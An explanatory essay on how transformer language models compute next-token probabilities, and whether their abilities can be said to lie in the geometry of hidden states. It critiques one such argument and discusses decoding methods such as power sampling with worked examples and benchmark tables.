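# Whether a language model's abilities can be located in the geometry of its hidden representations, and what "emergent" should mean for such claims

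## How a language model turns hidden vectors into text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write by picking a word, adding it to the text, and repeating the calculation for the longer text. The calculation uses lists of numbers, called vectors, which can be pictured as points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found considerable order in the positions of these points. Some conclude that a model's abilities, such as adding numbers or translating French, lie in that overall order rather than in any single part of the network. Whether they are right depends partly on how the calculation works and partly on what "geometry" and "ability" mean.

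### From a prompt to a hidden state

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "Thanks for all the" to explain the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, the four tokens become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These are only row numbers in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the four rows to get four token embeddings. In the simplest design, it then adds a position vector to each embedding, so that "all" in third place starts out different from "all" in tenth place.

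Training adjusts these vectors, together with all the other numbers in the network (its weights), until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in a very large body of text.

The layers come next, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer computes two updates for every position and adds them to the vector already there. The attention update is a weighted mixture of information from that position and the positions before it. The feedforward update works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as a sum:

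h(after layer ℓ) = h(after layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feedforward update

Each vector h is a hidden state, and the running sum at one position is the residual stream. A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding its opposite.

Attention brings in information from the surrounding text, so the same word has different hidden states in different contexts. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". The token embedding is the same in both phrases, but the hidden states in higher layers differ. In a model that works from left to right, information travels only forwards. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". Such a model has exactly the same hidden state at "it" in both sentences,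 because it has not yet reached the word that shows whether "it" means the chicken or the road. Anything the model computes from that word about the reference of "it" has to be stored at a later position.

After the last layer, the model rescales each vector once more in a step called layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The result at the last position of the prompt, which is the position of "the" in the example, is the final hidden state, d. The prompt affects the choice of the next token only through d.

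### From a hidden state to the next token

Every token i in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector w_i with as many entries as d. Many models simply reuse the token embeddings for this purpose, a practice that goes by the name of weight tying. The model scores token i by the inner product d·w_i: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything sum to one:

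P(next token = i) = exp(d·w_i) / Σ_j exp(d·w_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Given "Thanks for all the", the model outputs a probability for "fish", one for "help", and one for each of the tens of thousands of other tokens. A decoding procedure then chooses the next token, for example by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "fish", the model processes "Thanks for all the fish" and computes a new d.

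An example with two dimensions and a three-token vocabulary shows how this works. Let w_A = (1,0), w_B = (0,1) and w_C = (−1,0) be fixed, while d varies with the context.

| Final hidden state d | Scores of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| (1,1) | 1, 1, −1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| (4,0) | 4, 0, −4 | 0.98, 0.02, below 0.01 |
| (0,0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

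In the first context, d points in the same direction as w_A, at a right angle to w_B and opposite to w_C, so A is the most probable token and C the least. (The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Token A is e² times as probable as token B, about 7.4 times, because their scores differ by 2. In the second context, d lies midway between w_A and w_B, so those two tokens are equally probable. In the third context, d has the same direction as in the first but twice the length, which makes the model's preference for A much stronger. When d is at the origin, all three tokens are equally probable.

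### What "geometry" can refer to

The vectors enter the formula only through inner products, so the inner product is arguably the geometry that the output directly depends on. *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) accordingly uses it to measure similarity throughout the space. An inner product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Many studies use only the angle, but the angle alone does not determine the probabilities, which differ between the rows for (2,0) and (4,0) even though the angles are the same. Singh expects the angle and the inner product to give similar results in practice, because layer normalisation keeps vectors to similar lengths. That is reasonable for hidden states, but the normalisation does not act on the unembedding vectors, which can differ in length from token to token.

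Ordinary straight-line distance is a worse guide. Moving two units outward from (2,0) to (4,0) raises the probability of A from 0.87 to 0.98, while moving two units inward to (0,0) lowers it to 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is about 0.17 for the outward move and 0.66 for the inward one, so two steps of equal length differ almost fourfold in their effect on the output. For this reason, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that there is little reason to treat the space as flat, and that two hidden states should count as close when they lead to similar outputs. They also found that the midpoint of the straight line between two hidden states does not give an average of the two predictions. If "Paris" is a likely next word after one context and "Berlin" after another,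 both cities become less likely near the midpoint, and words that suit either context, such as "the", become more likely.

Other work studies subspaces, which are flat slices through the origin, like a line or a plane in ordinary space but usually with more dimensions. Lombardo and colleagues looked for the subspace at each layer that carries most of the information about the next token, and measured how far it turns from one layer to the next. To find it, they trained a correction for each layer, a linear map plus a shift, that makes the layer's hidden states readable with the unembedding vectors. With the correction, in two models with 32 billion weights, the token that the model finally predicted already ranked first at about a fifth of positions after the first layer. Without it, the unembedding vectors recovered almost nothing until the last layers. So a hidden state halfway up the network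 has the right number of dimensions for an inner product with w_i, but the result may be uninformative.

Angles between subspaces are also easy to misread, because intuitions from three dimensions fail in several thousand. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, works in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two small subspaces chosen at random are nearly at right angles. It therefore compares each measured angle with the angles between 1,000 random pairs of subspaces of the same size. Without this comparison, a near-right angle between, say, the directions for two digits could be mistaken for a discovery when chance would produce the same result.

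Finally, the hidden states may occupy only a curved surface inside the space, as cities occupy the surface of the Earth. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) models them as points on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The relevant distance might then be the one along the surface. This description is a proposal, and the softmax formula does not require it. The claim that an ability lies "in the geometry" is therefore not definite enough to test until someone specifies which vectors and which relations among them it refers to.

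### What counts as an ability

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model that samples from the full distribution therefore has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its abilities. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any right answer that a real model gives, even though it plainly cannot do arithmetic.

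An ability is better understood as a disposition, meaning that the model reliably succeeds at a class of tasks under stated conditions. Several recent definitions include reliability in different ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum probability of solving a task, to exclude lucky guesses. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so without a threshold it could be reported to have "solved the problem". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over many questions and prompt wordings, and requires the average to stay well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. It also separates latent abilities, which the right prompt or a change to the hidden states can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training.

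A model can succeed reliably by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model will always answer 57, which is correct. On their account, a model has an ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. To test whether an output is directed at addition, they propose varying the question. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". The model told to output 57 fails because it gives the same answer when 23 becomes 24. Harding and Sharadin grant that such a test cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same outputs in all conditions, and that one may then have to look inside the network. This is one reason to study where an ability is located, since evidence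 from inside the network can bear on whether the model has the ability at all.

They also define the model narrowly, as the function from a list of tokens to a list of scores. They treat the tokenizer, the prompt and the rule for picking tokens as background conditions. Their definition requires only that some suitable set of conditions exist. A stricter definition would name the conditions, which is worth doing when the aim is to separate what the vectors contribute from what the surrounding machinery does.

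A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right, is evidence of an ability, but sometimes poor evidence. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14 after additional training. The model often still gave the right answer but then kept writing, because the additional training had left out the signal that teaches it to stop. With that signal restored and the training data unchanged, the score was 66.44, higher than before the drop. The repaired model has different weights, but the faulty model's outputs already contained many of the right answers, so its low score was poor evidence that it had lost the ability to reason. Scores can also hide differences between the strongest models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities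 After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines benchmarks on which models now score too well for the results to separate them, and finds that the transcripts still contain information about which models are more capable.

We can ask two questions about any ability a model has. The first is where the ability is located. It could be in particular parts of the network, such as a few neurons or attention heads (the units that carry out attention), or in the arrangement of all the vectors together. The second is whether the ability is emergent, which can mean that the whole has a property no part has, that the property appears suddenly as models grow, or that nobody could deduce it from the parts even in principle. Singh places the abilities in the overall arrangement and calls them emergent for that reason, but one could accept the location and still deny that anything about it is emergent.

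## The argument that abilities lie in the organisation of the space

Singh argues from the way a transformer produces text that its abilities lie in the overall arrangement. Most steps of the argument are correct. The problem comes near the end, where Singh moves from the claim that the arrangement determines what the model writes to the claim that the abilities are in the arrangement rather than in the parts.

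### How the argument runs

Singh treats every full-width vector in the network as a point in one space, S. These vectors include the token embeddings, the hidden states after each layer, the sums inside a layer and the vectors after normalisation. Since a layer takes points of S and returns points of S, one can chain the layers and treat the whole network as a single function f, the composition function, which turns a context into one point:

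d = f(w_1, w_2, …, w_t)

Here w_1 to w_t are the embeddings of the tokens so far, and d is the final hidden state. Each token the model adds lengthens the context, so f produces a new point. Singh calls the resulting series of final hidden states the decoding walk. The organisation of S is the placement of all the token vectors and every vector the model could compute from any possible context.

The rest of the argument takes up only a paragraph in the paper. Written out as separate steps, it runs as follows:

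1. The composition function gives every context a final hidden state.
2. The next-token probabilities depend only on the inner products of that hidden state with the token vectors.
3. Under a fixed decoding procedure, these probabilities settle how the text goes on or, if the procedure draws at random, how likely each continuation is.
4. All the knowledge and skill that a model expresses comes out in the text it produces.
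5. The organisation of S consists of the positions of all token vectors and all vectors the model could compute.
6. So the organisation settles what the model writes, and with it the model's abilities.
7. So the abilities are embodied in the organisation rather than in specific neurons or layers.
8. A property of a whole system that belongs to no specific part is emergent "in the classical sense". So the abilities are emergent.

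Singh calls this conclusion Result 1.

### What speaks for it

The ability to add involves many hidden states. A hidden state close to the vector for "4" answers only one sum, while a model that can add needs a suitable hidden state after "2+2=", after "2+3=" and after a great many sums that nobody has ever typed in. A vector's position also has meaning only in relation to other vectors. In the two-dimensional example with tokens A, B and C, the hidden state (2,0) favoured A only because w_A pointed the same way, and rotating all the vectors through the same angle would leave every probability unchanged.

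Singh's definition of the organisation also has the right scope. An ability is a disposition, so it extends to questions the model has never received. The definition covers those questions too, because it includes every vector the model could compute.

The argument does not rely on attention, so it applies to any network that keeps a residual stream and compares the result with token vectors. Singh gives recurrent networks and several newer designs as examples. If a transformer and a recurrent network translate French equally well, a description of how each places its contexts relative to the French vocabulary might explain what they have in common, while a list of the transformer's attention heads does not.

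Singh also argues that small circuits explain too little, using the example of the induction head, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Copying does not explain how a model writes text that avoids repetition, and other circuits active at the same time may mask the effect of this one. An inventory of heads also needs an account of how their outputs combine. The residual stream adds these outputs together, so the account will have to refer to vectors and their relations.

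### Which context gets which point

On Singh's definition, however, the organisation does not determine what the model writes, because a set of points does not include which context produces each point. Suppose a model answers "2+2=" and "2+3=" correctly, and a second model is identical except that the final hidden states for these two prompts are swapped. Both models have the same token vectors and the same set of hidden states, so they have the same organisation, but the second model answers 5 to "2+2=" and 4 to "2+3=".

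The exchange can be extended to all 100 sums of two digits from 0 to 9 by reassigning their final hidden states at random. If each hidden state leads to a single answer, the new model would get about 7 of the 100 sums right on average, even though its set of hidden states would be the same as before. The set would be the same even if a hidden state carried traces of its context, so that one could tell from the vector alone that it came from "2+2=". After the exchange, that vector would still be in the set but would appear after "2+3=".

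In a footnote, Singh considers counting every point of the space as a valid vector, and suggests that the organisation would then be something like the space's shape or curvature. This weakens the argument further, because all models with the same number of dimensions would have the same set of points, and only the token vectors and the composition function could distinguish one model from another.

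In a forum comment, Singh compares the trained space to a fixed landscape. The prompt sets a ball rolling, and the ball's starting point and momentum determine its path. This comparison obscures the role of the composition function. Suppose that a prompt about Rome and a prompt about Oslo ended in exactly the same final hidden state, and that the model continued both with "The". The next final hidden state would again depend on the whole prompt, so it could lead to "Colosseum" in one case and "fjord" in the other. A position in the space therefore determines the probabilities for the next token but not the rest of the path. The paper itself describes the walk as non-Markovian, which means that the next step depends on more than the present position.

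The natural repair is to label each hidden state with the context that produces it. Singh comes close to this by listing the composition function among the things that determine the organisation. With the labels, the organisation does determine the next-token probabilities after every context. But the labelled hidden states and the token vectors, put through softmax, amount to the model's whole input-output function, and any system's input-output function trivially determines what it can do. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its function from tokens to scores. On that definition, the repaired claim amounts to little more than that a model's abilities lie in the model.

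A claim with more content would describe some regularity in how the model maps contexts to points. Suppose the final hidden states for the 100 sums lay along a line in the order of their answers, and raising either number by one always moved the hidden state one step along it. A researcher could then use the vectors for 50 of the sums to predict the vectors for the other 50, and the prediction could be wrong. The eight steps don't imply that such a regularity exists, so researchers have to look for it in each model and for each ability.

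### Four readings of "located in"

The labelled organisation is also only one of several things that determine what a model writes. The weights and architecture do too, since they determine the token vectors and the composition function, as Singh says. So do the training text, the training procedure and the random numbers used in training, which together determine the weights. But nobody would conclude that a model's ability to write French is located in those random numbers. Showing that the organisation determines what a model writes therefore gives no reason to prefer it to the weights as the location of an ability.

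Part of the difficulty is that "located in" can mean at least four things.

| Reading | What it means for an ability to be located in X | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by X | Two models with the same X, under the same decoding procedure, cannot differ in the ability | A derivation of the outputs from X |
| Readable from X | X carries information that the task requires, and a probe (a small model trained to read it) can recover it | A probe that succeeds on new examples |
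| Changeable through X | Altering X alters performance on the task in a predictable way | An intervention on X during a run |
| Confined to X | Everything specific to the ability is in X | Removing X destroys the ability, and damage elsewhere spares it |

Even for a simple ability such as making a verb agree with its subject, information can be readable from a model's hidden states without the ability being confined to them. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model with this ability gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe may be able to recover from the hidden states that the subject is plural. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that such a result is only a correlation, and the model may not rely on the information. They cite a stronger experiment, in which erasing information about grammatical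 number from a model's hidden states directly impaired its agreement. That supports the claim that agreement can be changed through the hidden states, but does not show that it is confined to them, since the weights that compute the number and respond to it also contribute.

Singh's argument, with the labels added, supports only the first reading. It involves no probe and no intervention, and it cannot rule out that an ability is confined to one component. Imagine a network in which a single layer does everything specific to French, so that removing this layer would destroy the model's French and spare its other abilities. The network still gives each context a final hidden state, and these hidden states still settle what it writes. All the premises are true of it, and the conclusion that its French is not in a specific layer is false. The inference to emergence has the same gap, because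 it requires that the abilities belong to no part of the system. (Whether a property of that kind would be emergent in the classical sense is a further question.)

The conclusion also covers more vectors than the premises do. The organisation of S includes the hidden states of every layer, but only the final hidden states enter the softmax formula. If two models have the same token vectors and the same final hidden state for every context, they assign the same probabilities to every text. Yet one might add digit by digit and carry while the other looks up stored answers, and their intermediate hidden states might have nothing in common. The argument can therefore establish at most that the labelled final hidden states, the token vectors and the decoding procedure together determine what the model does. A different decoding procedure could produce different text from the same vectors, and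 different vectors could give the same probabilities.

### Abilities, vehicles and exercises

Some philosophers would object to asking where an ability is. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, distinguishes an ability from its possessor, its exercise and its vehicle, which is the part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise the ability. A car, for example, has the ability to slow down. It exercises this ability when the driver presses the brake pedal, and the ability's vehicle is the brake mechanism. Unlike the brakes, the ability to slow down has no length, breadth or location.

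For a language model, the possessor is the model itself, the ability might be addition, and writing "4" after "2+2=" is an exercise of it. Kenny warns against identifying an ability with its vehicle, a mistake he says Descartes made by identifying the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Singh's abstract comes close to this mistake when it describes the abilities as "properties of this organization". The model, rather than the arrangement of its vectors, translates French, just as a car, rather than its brakes, slows down. One could reply that people who locate an ability are only speaking loosely about its vehicle. That seems fair, and the argument still works when reworded this way, but the question is then whether the organisation is the vehicle.

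The organisation of the space is a poor candidate for the vehicle of a model's abilities. Kenny (2010), in *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour*, describes vehicles as underlying actualities that account for the exercises of an ability, but most of the organisation is not actual, because it consists of hidden states that the model would compute but has not. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token contexts, and no model has computed hidden states for more than a tiny share of them. The weights, however, exist in full before anyone types a prompt, and they explain why each hidden state falls where it does. A complete labelled list of the hidden states that a model would compute is more like a description of its abilities than something that underlies them. The hidden states that it computes during a run are part of the exercise of an ability, much as the pressure in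 the brake fluid is part of a car's slowing down.

The fourth step, about skills coming out in text, makes it easy to confuse having an ability with exercising it. Harding and Sharadin separate the two with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail to do so in a badly lit room without losing the ability. Similarly, a language model's score changes with the prompt, the sampling procedure and even how text is split into tokens, while its weights stay the same. The opposite error is to infer an ability from successes. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It owed much of its score to three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

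This makes the missing labels more serious. Harding and Sharadin test for addition by varying the question. In geometric terms, they are testing where the final hidden state goes when the context changes, and an unlabelled set of points does not show this. They also allow an ability to be defined partly by what happens inside the model, for example by requiring that it represent a certain property of the input. If addition were defined as a procedure with carrying, the final hidden states would not even determine whether a model has the ability, because the model that looks up its answers would lack it despite having the same final hidden states as the model that carries.

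### Whether all layers share one space

Singh puts the hidden states of all layers into one space because the network adds the outputs of different layers, adds the outputs of different attention heads, and compares final hidden states with vectors from the input table. In models with a separate encoder, which processes the input text, every decoder layer also uses the encoder's output. Singh reasons that these operations would make sense only if each dimension had the same meaning throughout. Singh infers from this that all layers work at the same level of abstraction, contrary to the common view that higher layers represent more abstract features.

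Addition does not require each entry to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. If one layer writes (3,0) and a later layer writes (0,5), the sum (3,5) preserves both numbers, whatever each of them stands for. A layer can also add −3 to the first entry and then use that entry for something else. Later layers only need weights suited to what earlier layers have left. Moreover, the comparison with the input table happens only in models with weight tying.

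Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested the idea of a shared space by rearranging the layers of trained models without retraining them. In a 32-layer version of Llama 2, skipping a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm, but skipping an early layer was catastrophic. Hidden states from different middle layers also pointed in similar directions. In a 40-layer version, the layers fell into four or five groups by this measure: the first layer, the next three, the large middle, and the last one or two. The researchers suggest that the model may have separate spaces for the beginning, middle and end.

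Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found a similar division in the 24 layers of GPT-2-Medium by copying one layer's weights into another layer's place. For many pairs between layers 4 and 8, the next-token probabilities hardly changed, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.04. For every pair that included the first or the last layer, the divergence was above 2. This fits the finding that unembedding vectors recover almost nothing from hidden states before the last layers without a trained correction. So the middle layers seem to share a space, but the claim that all layers do is too strong.

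The claim about abstraction is weaker, because layers can share a space and still perform different computations in it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre one, performance fell quickly to the level of guessing, the worst result of any rearrangement they tried. Running the middle layers in reverse or random order reduced performance less. The rearrangements generally hurt performance more on problems that require mathematics or abstract reasoning than on commonsense questions. A natural explanation is that some later layers build on the results of earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single level of abstraction.

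Similarity between hidden states is also a weak guide to which layers a model can do without. Garcia used a standard measure of this similarity to choose a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 9.6 percent. Garcia also chose a layer by measuring how much the output changed when two layers were swapped. Removing that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5 percent, so measuring the output gave information that the geometry of the hidden states did not.

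### Whether a model learns from its prompt

Language models often do better on a problem when the prompt includes worked examples of the same kind, which is called in-context learning. Singh argues that this is not learning, because the weights do not change and different prompts merely lead to different final hidden states.

The paper illustrates this with a small model trained to grade answers. The prompt consists of a question, a marking scheme, six graded answers and a seventh for the model to grade. A map of the similarities between the model's token vectors has stripes and squares that follow these sections, as if the model had recognised the format. Singh's simpler explanation is that section markers occur with all sorts of tokens and so resemble none of them closely, while brackets and numbers often occur together and so resemble one another. That may well account for the pattern,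 but it does not explain how a model could use six grades to arrive at the seventh.

A fixed function can carry out a learning procedure even though the weights do not change. Take a function that receives some pairs (x, y) and a new value of x. It computes the slope Σxy/Σx² from the pairs and multiplies the new x by it. Given the pairs (1,3) and (2,6) and a new x of 4, it returns 12. Given (1,5) and (2,10) and the same new x, it returns 20. The formula stays the same, but the function has fitted a line to data, which is learning in the ordinary statistical sense. It is equally true that two different inputs led to two different outputs, but that does not explain why the second output is 20 or what the function would return for other examples.

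The idea is older than the transformer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it to work on "fixed-weight learning" by Cotter, Conwell and Younger in the 1990s, and to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to fit functions to examples in its input. According to the review, it is unsurprising that language models learn in context, because next-token prediction has the form needed to train a network to learn. The network makes a prediction and then receives the correct token as part of its next input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines in-context learning as a process in which the parameters stay frozen, only the hidden states change, and the examples act as temporary training data.

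Even the claim that the weights stay the same depends partly on how one writes the equations. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer, removing the context and making a particular small change to the feedforward weights gives the same result as keeping the context. This does not show that the change is useful, because the equation also holds for unhelpful contexts. But it does make it hard to argue that a model has not learned just because its stored weights have not changed.

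Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a related mistake, which is to conclude that language models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because their training rewards next-token prediction. It is much the same mistake to conclude that a model learns nothing in context because different contexts give different vectors. In-context learning is also another case in which the labels matter to the question of location. The slope-fitting function is a learner because of how its output depends on the examples, and a set of outputs without their inputs does not contain that information.

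### The HellaSwag experiments

The paper's experiments test the further idea that vectors in S represent concepts and that one can build the vector for a longer passage from the vectors for its words. Singh tested 14 models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model must pick the most sensible of four endings for a short passage.

In the first experiment, Singh condensed the context before the model used it, for instance by averaging the token vectors of each sentence. Singh tried many variants, including plain averages, averages that gave later words more weight, and vectors from different layers. The best reached about 84 to 85 percent of the model's normal score. In the second experiment, Singh chose endings by vector similarity instead of next-token prediction, picking the ending whose vector had the highest inner product or cosine similarity with the context's vector. This method reached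 up to 96 percent of the normal score.

These percentages look better than they are, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If a model normally answers half of them correctly, guessing would earn 50 percent of its normal score, and a relative score of 85 percent would mean that 42.5 percent of the answers were correct. Sun and colleagues use a fairer scale for their own benchmarks, on which guessing counts as 0 and the intact model as 1. On that scale, the same result would be 0.70. For a weaker model that normally gets 35 percent right, the same relative score would be less than 0.5. The best score among many schemes is also likely to be partly due to luck, unless the scheme is tested again on new questions.

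The second experiment bears more directly on location. It suggests that much of the information needed to choose an ending can be read from the positions of the vectors, without the softmax step. However, it does not support locating abilities in the arrangement rather than in the components. For Flan-T5-XL, one of the larger models, the ten best schemes all used vectors from the top of the stack, after every layer had contributed to them. Singh counts the results as some evidence for the theory that vectors represent concepts, but concludes that the theory is not proven.

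## What depends on the decoding procedure

Singh states the result for "a fixed decoding procedure", and the condition is necessary. With the same weights and vectors, a model may answer a question correctly every time under one procedure and never under another. How much this matters depends on how much scores change with the decoder, and on whether the decoder adds something or only draws on what the model already contains.

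### The common decoders

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them.

The most common adjustment is temperature. The decoder divides every score by a number T before applying softmax. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the decoder in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the tokens that were already more likely. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

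Dividing the score d·w_i by the temperature T is the same as dividing the final hidden state d by T, so halving the temperature is equivalent to doubling the length of every final hidden state. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, lowering the temperature to 0.5 at (2,0) has the same effect as moving to (4,0). An engineer could build this change into the weights by rescaling the gain and offset of the last normalisation step, so whether a low temperature belongs to the decoder or to the geometry is partly a matter of convention. The length of d has no effect on greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score.

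Nucleus sampling sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a limit such as 0.95, and draws from that group. This removes the thousands of improbable tokens that would otherwise occasionally appear and derail a long text.

Majority voting works on finished answers. The decoder samples, say, 16 complete solutions to a maths problem and returns the most common final number, even if the solutions that reach it differ in every other respect.

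*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling as a way to improve language models' reasoning without further training. The probability p(x) of a text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling aims to draw each text with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1, so that texts the model already gives a high probability come up more often. This is similar to sampling at a low temperature but not equivalent, as a small example shows.

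### A two-token example

Suppose a model answers a question with two tokens, each either a or b. It gives "ab" a probability of 0.45, "ba" 0.28, "bb" 0.27 and "aa" zero. (The example adapts one by Karan and Du.) The first token is then a with probability 0.45 and b with 0.55. After a, the model always continues with b. After b, it continues with a 51 percent of the time and with b 49 percent.

Greedy decoding picks b first, because 0.55 is greater than 0.45, and then picks a. It returns "ba" every time, although "ab" is by far the most likely answer. Voting over many samples returns "ab". The table gives the share of runs in which each decoder returns each answer.

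| Decoder | "ab" | "ba" | "bb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, limit 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Voting, as the number of samples grows | towards 100% | towards 0% | towards 0% |

Temperature 0.5 and power sampling with α = 2 both square probabilities, but they can shift the choice of first token in opposite directions. Suppose token a has probability 0.45 and leads to one answer, while token b has probability 0.55, split between two answers with probabilities 0.28 and 0.27. Low temperature squares each token's probability, so a gets a weight of 0.45² = 0.2025 and b gets 0.55² = 0.3025, which increases b's share. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding, so a still gets 0.2025 but b gets only 0.28² + 0.27²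 = 0.1513, which increases a's share.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods always differ in this way. A token's power-sampling weight is its low-temperature weight times the sum of p^α over all possible continuations. In the example, this sum is 1 for a, which has a single certain continuation, and about 0.50 for b. Multiplying b's low-temperature weight, 0.3025, by 0.50 gives the 0.1513 above. The methods agree at the last token because nothing follows it.

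If the right answer is "ab", greedy decoding always fails on this question and voting nearly always succeeds; if it is "ba", the results are reversed. The model is the same in both cases, so the arrangement of its vectors doesn't determine which of the two scores should count as the model's.

### Power sampling on real models

Exact power sampling is out of reach, since the decoder would have to add up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead, which only ever compares two texts. The decoder writes a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in everything written so far, rewrites the text from there to the end of the block, and either keeps the new version or returns to the old one. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block. It keeps a new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

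A = min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of arriving at x′ when rewriting x. In the two-token example with α = 2, let the decoder rewrite the whole answer by plain sampling. It always accepts a move from "ba" to "ab", and accepts the reverse move with a probability of 0.28/0.45, or 62 percent. If it continues long enough, the three answers occur in the proportions that power sampling calls for.

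Karan and Du tried this with α = 4 on three models with up to about 7 billion weights. They compared it with plain sampling, with sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and a standard algorithm, GRPO, raises the probability of the successful attempts. The tests were MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, scored by how often another model prefers the answer to a reference answer). All scores are percentages.

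| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| – low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| – power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| – after reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| – low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
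| – power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| – after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| – low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| – power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| – after reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

Changing the decoding procedure can raise a model's score substantially without changing its weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B goes from solving about half of the MATH500 problems to about three quarters, which is close to the result of reinforcement learning. Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, and power sampling adds the other 5.8. Power sampling's largest advantage over reinforcement learning is about 60 points, for Phi-3.5 on HumanEval, partly because the training had lowered that model's score.

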